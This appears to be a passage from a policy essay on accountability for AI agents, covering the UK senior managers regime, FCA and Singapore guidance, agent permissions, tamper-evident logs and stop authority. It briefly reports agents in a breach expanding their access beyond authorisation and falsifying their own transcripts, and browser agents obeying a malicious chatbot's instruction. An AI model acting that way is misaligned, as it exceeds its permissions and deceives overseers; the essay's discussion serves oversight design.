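A firm can clearly name the person responsible for a job and still choose someone badly placed to do it. TSB put Abarca in charge of checking SABIS, a supplier he had recently helped to run. His knowledge of the company was presumably useful, but it may also have made him too ready to accept what it told him.

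### How often regulators enforce the regime

Fines for poor management of this kind have been rare. In the first case under the regime, in 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. That case concerned his own actions, whereas Abarca's required the regulators to decide how closely he should have supervised other people. Abarca's fine came five years after the migration.

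A low number of fines is hard to interpret. Managers may be more careful because they know a regulator could question them. Or regulators may avoid cases that depend on what counts as reasonable, which managers would eventually notice. In an evaluation the PRA published in 2020, most of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the firms were describing their own industry to their own regulator, and the survey can't separate the regime's effect from everything else that changed in banking after the crisis.

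The regime can also produce paperwork that looks like control. TSB had a responsibilities map, a grid of assurance questions, signed attestations from every executive and a virtual data room for the evidence, including the SABIS letter. A manager who expects a regulator to ask about reasonable steps has a reason to collect such documents, and collecting them takes less effort than challenging a supplier. Abarca's fine discourages this to some extent, because the PRA looked at whether he had tested the assurance and did not credit him just for having it.

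### Fewer checks on appointments

The regulators now want to make the regime cheaper. Some changes took effect in April 2026, and on 22 October the FCA and PRA also proposed abolishing the annual certification of staff below the senior managers. The regime covers about 139,000 people, including senior managers, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). For some senior roles, such as the chair of a bank's risk committee, the firm would carry out its own checks and notify the regulator instead of waiting for approval. The FCA expects firms' annual compliance costs to fall by about 53 per cent from £434.5 million.

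Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that unsuitable people could be appointed. The risk is real but limited, because the most senior posts would still need approval and managers appointed by notification alone would keep the duty of responsibility. The National Law Review reports that the head of operations would also still need approval, because of the risks from AI and cyberattacks.

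The FCA also wants to abolish the category of senior manager that Abarca belonged to, a catch-all for executives who run an area of the business but have no other designated role. Firms would have to reassign their responsibilities to other senior managers. Law firms disagree about whether this would affect banks. National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) says the change would apply only to firms that the FCA alone regulates. If it does reach banks, a broad responsibility such as technology could pass to a manager who has more other duties and less time for it.

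Under a less noticed proposal, firms would still have to keep their statements and maps up to date but would no longer routinely send them to the regulators. A copy that the regulator already holds is good evidence of who was responsible before a failure. If only the firm has the document, investigators will need some way to show that nobody changed it after the failure. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes would take effect later that year if Parliament passes the necessary bill.

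### Guidance on managers' responsibility for AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that regulators were not doing enough about AI in finance. It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, the committee also asked for guidance on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI and the level of assurance expected from them.

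The FCA published its AI guidance on 19 October, with 20 short case studies and no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. They need not be technical experts, but must understand enough to oversee and challenge what their staff are doing.

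The FCA also warns firms against relying too heavily on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. If somebody has to intervene to prevent poor outcomes, the firm should consider changing the system or how it uses the system. The retailer could follow this advice by giving its reviewing agent current refund records, which would help more than telling the employee to concentrate.

The FCA found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would oversee them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for raising them or challenging a decision, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). Something similar happened to the warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

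It is more doubtful whether the FCA has answered the committee's question about assurance. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the guidance "shines little light on regulatory expectations". Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA reminded firms on 24 November that their obligations for AI agents stay with the business and its senior managers. The reminder makes clear who answers to the regulator, but it doesn't specify how much checking is enough.

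The notice on Abarca may be more useful to a manager who wants to know that. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service agent from a supplier, which builds it on another company's model and runs it on a third company's servers. The supplier writes that it feels comfortable the agent is ready. After the TSB case, the manager responsible should ask which tests are finished, who checked the other companies' claims and whether earlier faults have changed the assessment. The right contract clauses won't be enough. The comparison with TSB is imperfect, because the developer may update the model after the bank has approved the agent, and checks that were reasonable at the time may then be out of date.

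### What AI developers have to do

The UK regime applies to financial firms, not to OpenAI or Anthropic as developers. In the United States, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois's SB 315 makes audits a legal duty, but only from 2028.

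Neither a board committee nor an audit gives a named manager defined duties. A committee shares responsibility among its members, which is usually how the problem of many hands begins. An auditor could find that nobody at a company was responsible for approving the restart of a dangerous test, and recommend giving someone that duty. But unless the company did so, an investigator would have no particular person to question after the next failure.

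Both could still provide an independent check, which a named manager can't. TSB's directors relied on one man's account of a supplier he knew well, and a good outside auditor might have asked to see the letter. Audits would also help show whether a manager's steps had been reasonable, because someone else would have recorded the state of the controls before the failure.

A developer could adopt the bank model without waiting for a law. Its statement of responsibilities might make one executive answerable for isolating test systems, including those that contractors run, and another for approving a restart after a security incident. Had OpenAI done this, the senators could have asked the executive responsible for approving the 7 July restart to explain it, instead of writing only to Altman. Without a regulator, though, the company would decide whether its own executive had taken reasonable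 steps, and it could rewrite the statement at any time.

Naming someone in advance can also become one of Hood's methods of blame avoidance if the job carries no power. A company could name a mid-level safety manager who has no budget and can't delay a launch, then point to that person's statement of responsibilities after an accident. Abarca sat on TSB's executive committee and had already helped to postpone the migration once. A developer's board should be able to show that the person it names has comparable power to delay a launch.

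## Agent identities, decision records and the power to stop

A regulator can use a statement of responsibilities to identify which manager to question, but it doesn't show which agent made a payment or on whose authority, and it doesn't let anyone stop the next payment. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers these matters in detail. A minister launched the framework in Davos on 22 January, according to the digital ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

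### What Singapore asks of companies

IMDA's advice has four parts. The first is to limit an agent's powers before it starts work. A company should consider how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it, then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over written instructions because an agent may ignore an instruction.

The second part sets out people's responsibilities. Leaders set the goals and permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agents, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report problems. A person should approve sensitive steps such as deleting data or making payments, and the company should regularly check that its approvers are paying attention.

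The third part covers technical controls. Companies should test agents separately and together, introduce them gradually and keep logs that nobody can delete. The fourth covers users, who should know what an agent can do and whom to contact when it fails. Staff should also keep the skills to do the work by hand.

Dayos, a Singapore software company, applied the first part to its own IT helpdesk. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos saves $121,000 a year in licence fees, but IMDA gives no error rates, so it is unclear how many mistakes this arrangement catches.

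The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Most of the framework's advice covers what a company "should consider", so a company could adopt only the cheapest parts and still claim to follow it.

IMDA also tells companies to have a way to take agents offline, but it doesn't say which role should have that power or how quickly that person must respond. It also doesn't cover staffing or what happens to an employee who stops the agents by mistake. Some vagueness is reasonable in advice meant for both helpdesks and banks, but the retailer in the refund example could follow most of the advice and still leave the employee who watches the queue unable to pause it.

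### An identity and narrower permissions for each agent

The retailer's agents share one login, so its payments system can't identify which one is logged in. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity and listing them all in a central register. An agent's permissions should be limited to its task, expire after a set time and never exceed those of the person who authorised it.

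For refunds, this could work in four steps:

1. The head of customer service authorises the orchestrating agent to settle today's claims, up to £500 each, until midnight.
2. For each claim, the orchestrating agent passes on only part of that permission. One agent can open the customer's message. Another can read the order and its refunds but can't change them. A third can prepare one payment.
3. Before any money leaves, the payments system checks the permission against its own ledger. It refuses a payment if the permission has expired or if the order's total refunds would exceed its price.
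4. The permissions expire when the claim closes, and the register keeps a record of whose authority each one came from.

If the earlier refunds were for the full price, the third step would have blocked all 90 duplicates, even if every agent and the employee missed them.

IMDA's rule that an agent can't have more power than its human user would not have prevented Amazon's December outage, because the agent, Kiro, reportedly had only the engineer's permissions.

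Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses a similar method for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent can use and caps its total payments. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. This is the company's own system, and IMDA gives no figures for errors or losses. The cap also can't stop a wrong payment that falls within it, as each of the retailer's duplicates did.

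There is better evidence that instructions alone are unreliable. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a web browser. When a malicious chatbot told an agent to visit an arbitrary web address, the agent sometimes obeyed. In another test, agents often included unnecessary personal details in applications for social assistance. These tests support enforcing limits in software, though they don't measure how well such limits work.

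IMDA would let a company tie an agent's identity to a department or a supervising agent, which might leave an investigator with no particular person to question. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule that would bind each agent's identity to its owner's verified legal identity. The same would apply to any agents it helped create. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, designed this rule for closed markets of agents and have not tested it.

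IMDA concedes that existing identity systems work poorly when agents create sub-agents or act for several people with different permissions. The second step may therefore be hard to build today. The third is much easier, because a payments system can reject a duplicate without any information about agents.

### A record of who decided what

An ordinary log might show that a payment left at 14:05, but not why the agent was allowed to make it. In April 2026 Solozobov proposed delegated responsibility attribution to address this. For each delegation, the company would record the task and its conditions, what the agent was authorised to do, which rules it consulted, and which agent produced which part of the result. Each record would also link to the record of whoever delegated the task.

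For one of the duplicate refunds, the reviewing agent's record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Delegated by | Orchestrating agent, on the authority of the head of customer service |
| Task | Check claim 218 for an earlier refund |
| Permission | Can read order records; no access to the payments ledger |
| Rule | Pass the claim if there is no earlier refund |
| Information used | Order records, last updated at 02:00 |
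| Result | No earlier refund found, 14:05 |

An investigator could see at once that the information was twelve hours old and that the agent had no access to the ledger. The investigator would then ask who refused that access, a question that would not have come up from reading the logs used in failure attribution.

Solozobov describes the problem that a record captures the data a system had, which may differ from the data it should have had. Without the time of the last update, the entry for a duplicate claim would look exactly like the entry for a valid one.

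The agent's own explanation is less useful. Solozobov warns that an agent may cite a rule that had no effect on what it did, so he wants other software to confirm that the agent made the checks it claims to have made. At the retailer, the payments system could record whether anyone had checked the ledger.

Agents also must not be able to alter the record afterwards. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the entry before it. If an agent alters Monday's entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, so the retailer could send the latest one to its auditor each evening for later comparison.

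This shows whether anyone has changed an entry, but not whether the entry was true when written. In the Hugging Face breach, agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. The systems that carry out an agent's actions should therefore write the important entries, and the agent should not have permission to write them.

Logs with linked codes are an established technique, but Solozobov, an independent researcher, has not built his scheme for chains of agents. By his own ratings, his proposals would only partly supply four of the six kinds of evidence he thinks a good record needs. He also accepts that a company can't force an outside supplier to reveal how its model reached a decision. The retailer could at least require its supplier, by contract, to record what the reviewing agent read and when.

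### Why an approve button is weak protection

Many companies would rather add a human approver than rebuild their permissions. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that agents need more than an approver. They call an agent's freedom to choose how to pursue its goal "delegated discretion". Anyone who gives an agent a goal also gives it some of this freedom, and a person who approves only the final result may never see how the agent used it.

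The idea fits the Hugging Face breach well. Singh writes that the agents used their discretion to expand their access beyond what OpenAI had authorised. The idea explains less about the refunds, because people had already decided which records the agents would read.

Approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and intervene before it spreads, according to Data & Society (2026). The retailer's employee had too little time to recognise the mistake and no power to intervene. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a talk based on the primer, Singh says oversight shouldn't be a burden on individual users. He wants organisations to provide training, rights to audit, and real authority to pause or redirect an agent's work.

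The evidence that approval fails under a heavy load is mostly indirect, such as the Patriot operators' ten-second vetoes and the research on complacency that the NTSB reviewed. IMDA warns that approvers grow tired of alerts and trust agents too much, but it gives no measurements. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, eased approvers' work by letting its coding agents run some commands in closed environments without asking. This suggests that constant requests were a nuisance, but it doesn't show how many mistakes approvers missed.

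The rejection rates and review times that IMDA suggests tracking are easy to misread. If only four of 400 claims are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of them, and someone who approves everything has almost the same rate. The retailer could learn more by adding 20 known duplicates to the queue and stopping payment on any the reviewer missed. If she caught six of them when reviewing 400 claims a day and 19 when reviewing 80, the workload would be the likely reason for the misses.

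IMDA also recommends keeping approval requests short. The employee's one-line summary met that recommendation but left out the most important fact, which was whether the ledger showed an earlier refund.

### Who can stop the agents, and how fast

The duplicates cost the retailer about £1,700 an hour. If the employee had noticed them after half an hour and been able to pause payments, the company would have lost less than £850 instead of £13,500.

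To make this possible, the retailer could name the reviewer on shift as the person with stop authority. She would get an alert if refunds rose well above their usual rate, or if several customers claimed twice for the same order. She would then have ten minutes to respond, during which a real fault would cost about £280. If nobody answered, payments would stop automatically. IMDA similarly recommends blocking an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable.

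A pause has to reach every agent working on the task. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking work that agents pass to other agents, so that an overseer can stop all of it. They also suggest intervening in stages, first slowing particular agents and pausing the whole system only if necessary. The retailer has a simpler option because every refund goes through one payments system, which can refuse them all.

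Staffing depends on the hours the agents run. Covering all 168 hours in a week takes at least five employees working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If that costs too much, the retailer could hold overnight claims until the morning.

The reviewer also needs protection if she stops the system by mistake. Suppose an hour's pause costs £100 in overtime and vouchers for delayed customers. Since a real fault costs £1,700 an hour, pausing is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 6 per cent. She could be wrong nine times out of ten and still save the company money. If her manager reprimands her for the first false alarm, she'll probably wait too long next time.

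The company could promise in writing not to penalise a pause made in good faith, and not to count the delayed claims against her targets. She would only have to record her reason. This proposal has no published test behind it, and it suits refunds better than some other work. In a hospital, pausing the software that ranks patients could itself do harm, so staff would need a manual system ready before anyone paused it.

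Restarting should be a separate decision from stopping. The reviewer may know enough to stop payments without knowing whether the repair worked, and the head of customer service has a deadline to meet. The finance director would be a better choice, since he could refuse a restart and would have to record his reasons for allowing one. Making these powers clear in advance would help avoid the kind of uncertainty that exists over whether the OpenAI staff who let a test continue on 27 June could have stopped it.

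### A workload that people can manage

A proper ledger check takes four minutes, so a reviewer who spends six hours of her shift on checks can do 90. The retailer would need five reviewers for 400 claims. If each costs £150 a day, the four extra reviewers cost £600 a day and pay for themselves only if they prevent a £13,500 loss about once a month.

Sorting the claims, as Dayos does with its helpdesk requests, would be cheaper. Software could compare every claim with the live ledger and automatically pay those under £200 with no earlier refund. Suppose that covers 350 claims on a typical day. The employee would check the other 50 before payment, with the ledger entry in front of her, and a random 30 of the 350 afterwards. These 80 checks would take five hours and 20 minutes.

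The random checks would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected 90 of the 350 automatic payments. If a fault affected only four, she would have about a 30 per cent chance of finding an affected payment that day, rising to 83 per cent over five days if the fault continued. The retailer has to decide whether it can accept small losses for that long.

If 90 duplicates arrived on top of her usual 50 claims, the checks before payment alone would take her more than nine hours. Some customers would have to wait, so the head of customer service would have to accept sometimes missing the one-day target.

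| Decision | Owner | Information needed | Power to stop | Consequence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline and rules for automatic payment | Head of customer service | Daily refunds, complaints and backlog | Can suspend the whole system | Explains the loss to the board |
| Each agent's permissions | Platform engineer | What each agent can reach; requests for access, including refused ones | Can revoke any agent's permissions | Justifies the access granted or refused |
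| Number of claims per reviewer | Operations manager | Time per check; results of planted errors | Can hold claims above the limit | Explains why the queue was too long |
| Design of the reviewing agent | A named manager at the supplier | Which records it reads and how old they are | Can make it refuse every claim | Repairs the agent; the supplier may owe compensation |
| Each claim sent for review | Employee | The claim and its ledger entry | Can pause all payments | Explains her approvals; no penalty for a pause in good faith |
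| Restart after a pause | Finance director | The cause and a test of the repair | Can refuse the restart | Explains the decision to the board |

The employee's name would no longer be on 350 payments she had no time to check. If the rule for automatic payments turned out to be wrong, the head of customer service would have to explain it.

### Cost, privacy and defensive records

These controls are excessive for many uses of AI. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent in a large organisation, and a shop whose only agent sorts product photos doesn't need a finance director to approve a restart. The controls make more sense when an agent can move money, delete data or access other people's systems.

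They also create detailed records about employees. IMDA suggests using data analysis to find "outlier" reviewers, whose decisions differ from the norm. If most of the retailer's reviewers approved claims within seconds, the outlier would be the one who opened the ledger and rejected 20. A manager who relied on this analysis might discipline the only person doing the job properly. The retailer could reduce this risk by using the timings to set workloads and looking at an individual's record only after a failure or a specific complaint.

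Customers' information needs protection too. The retailer may later have to erase personal data, which it couldn't do if the data were in a log that nobody can alter. The retailer could keep names and bank details in a separate database and put only a reference number in the log. Terminal 3 uses reference numbers to hide employees' details from its payroll agent.

People may also write records to protect themselves, which is a harder problem. Cranefield and Oren cite March and Olsen's finding that people who know they may have to account for a decision become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. The operations manager might send all 400 claims back to the employee so that the record showed human review, even though she couldn't review them properly. That would give the retailer a better defence on paper without shortening the queue.

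It would help if decision records contained facts instead of justifications. An entry showing that somebody opened the ledger for three minutes is harder to fake than a statement that the reviewer was satisfied. Planting errors and recording whether reviewers catch them is better still, because it shows whether the reviews work. Neither removes the incentive to write defensively, so a board should also question the people involved.

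### Harm without a faulty step

A good record may show that every agent followed its rules. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a second agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Both work as intended, but the customer doesn't get the promised refund. Pricing agents at competing companies might also react to one another's prices until they all charge more, even though none was instructed to collude.

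Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that the properties of individual agents may not predict the harm they do as a group. They would monitor the whole system for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents. Circuit breakers could then slow or stop the activity before anyone had worked out the cause. This is still a proposal, and it depends on choosing the right signs to watch. For instance, a limit on total refunds would not detect that customers were getting too few.

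Adding reviewers wouldn't necessarily help, because each might see only one agent's work. Singh argues that their findings have to inform a judgement about the whole system. Tech Policy Press's *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* points out that many bad outcomes occur when a system works exactly as designed, and traces them to earlier decisions about its goals and trade-offs.

Somebody therefore has to answer for how the agents work together, as well as for each agent. At the retailer this would be the head of customer service, who could ask each week how many promised refunds had not reached customers. She would have to explain a high number to the board even if no agent or employee had broken a rule.
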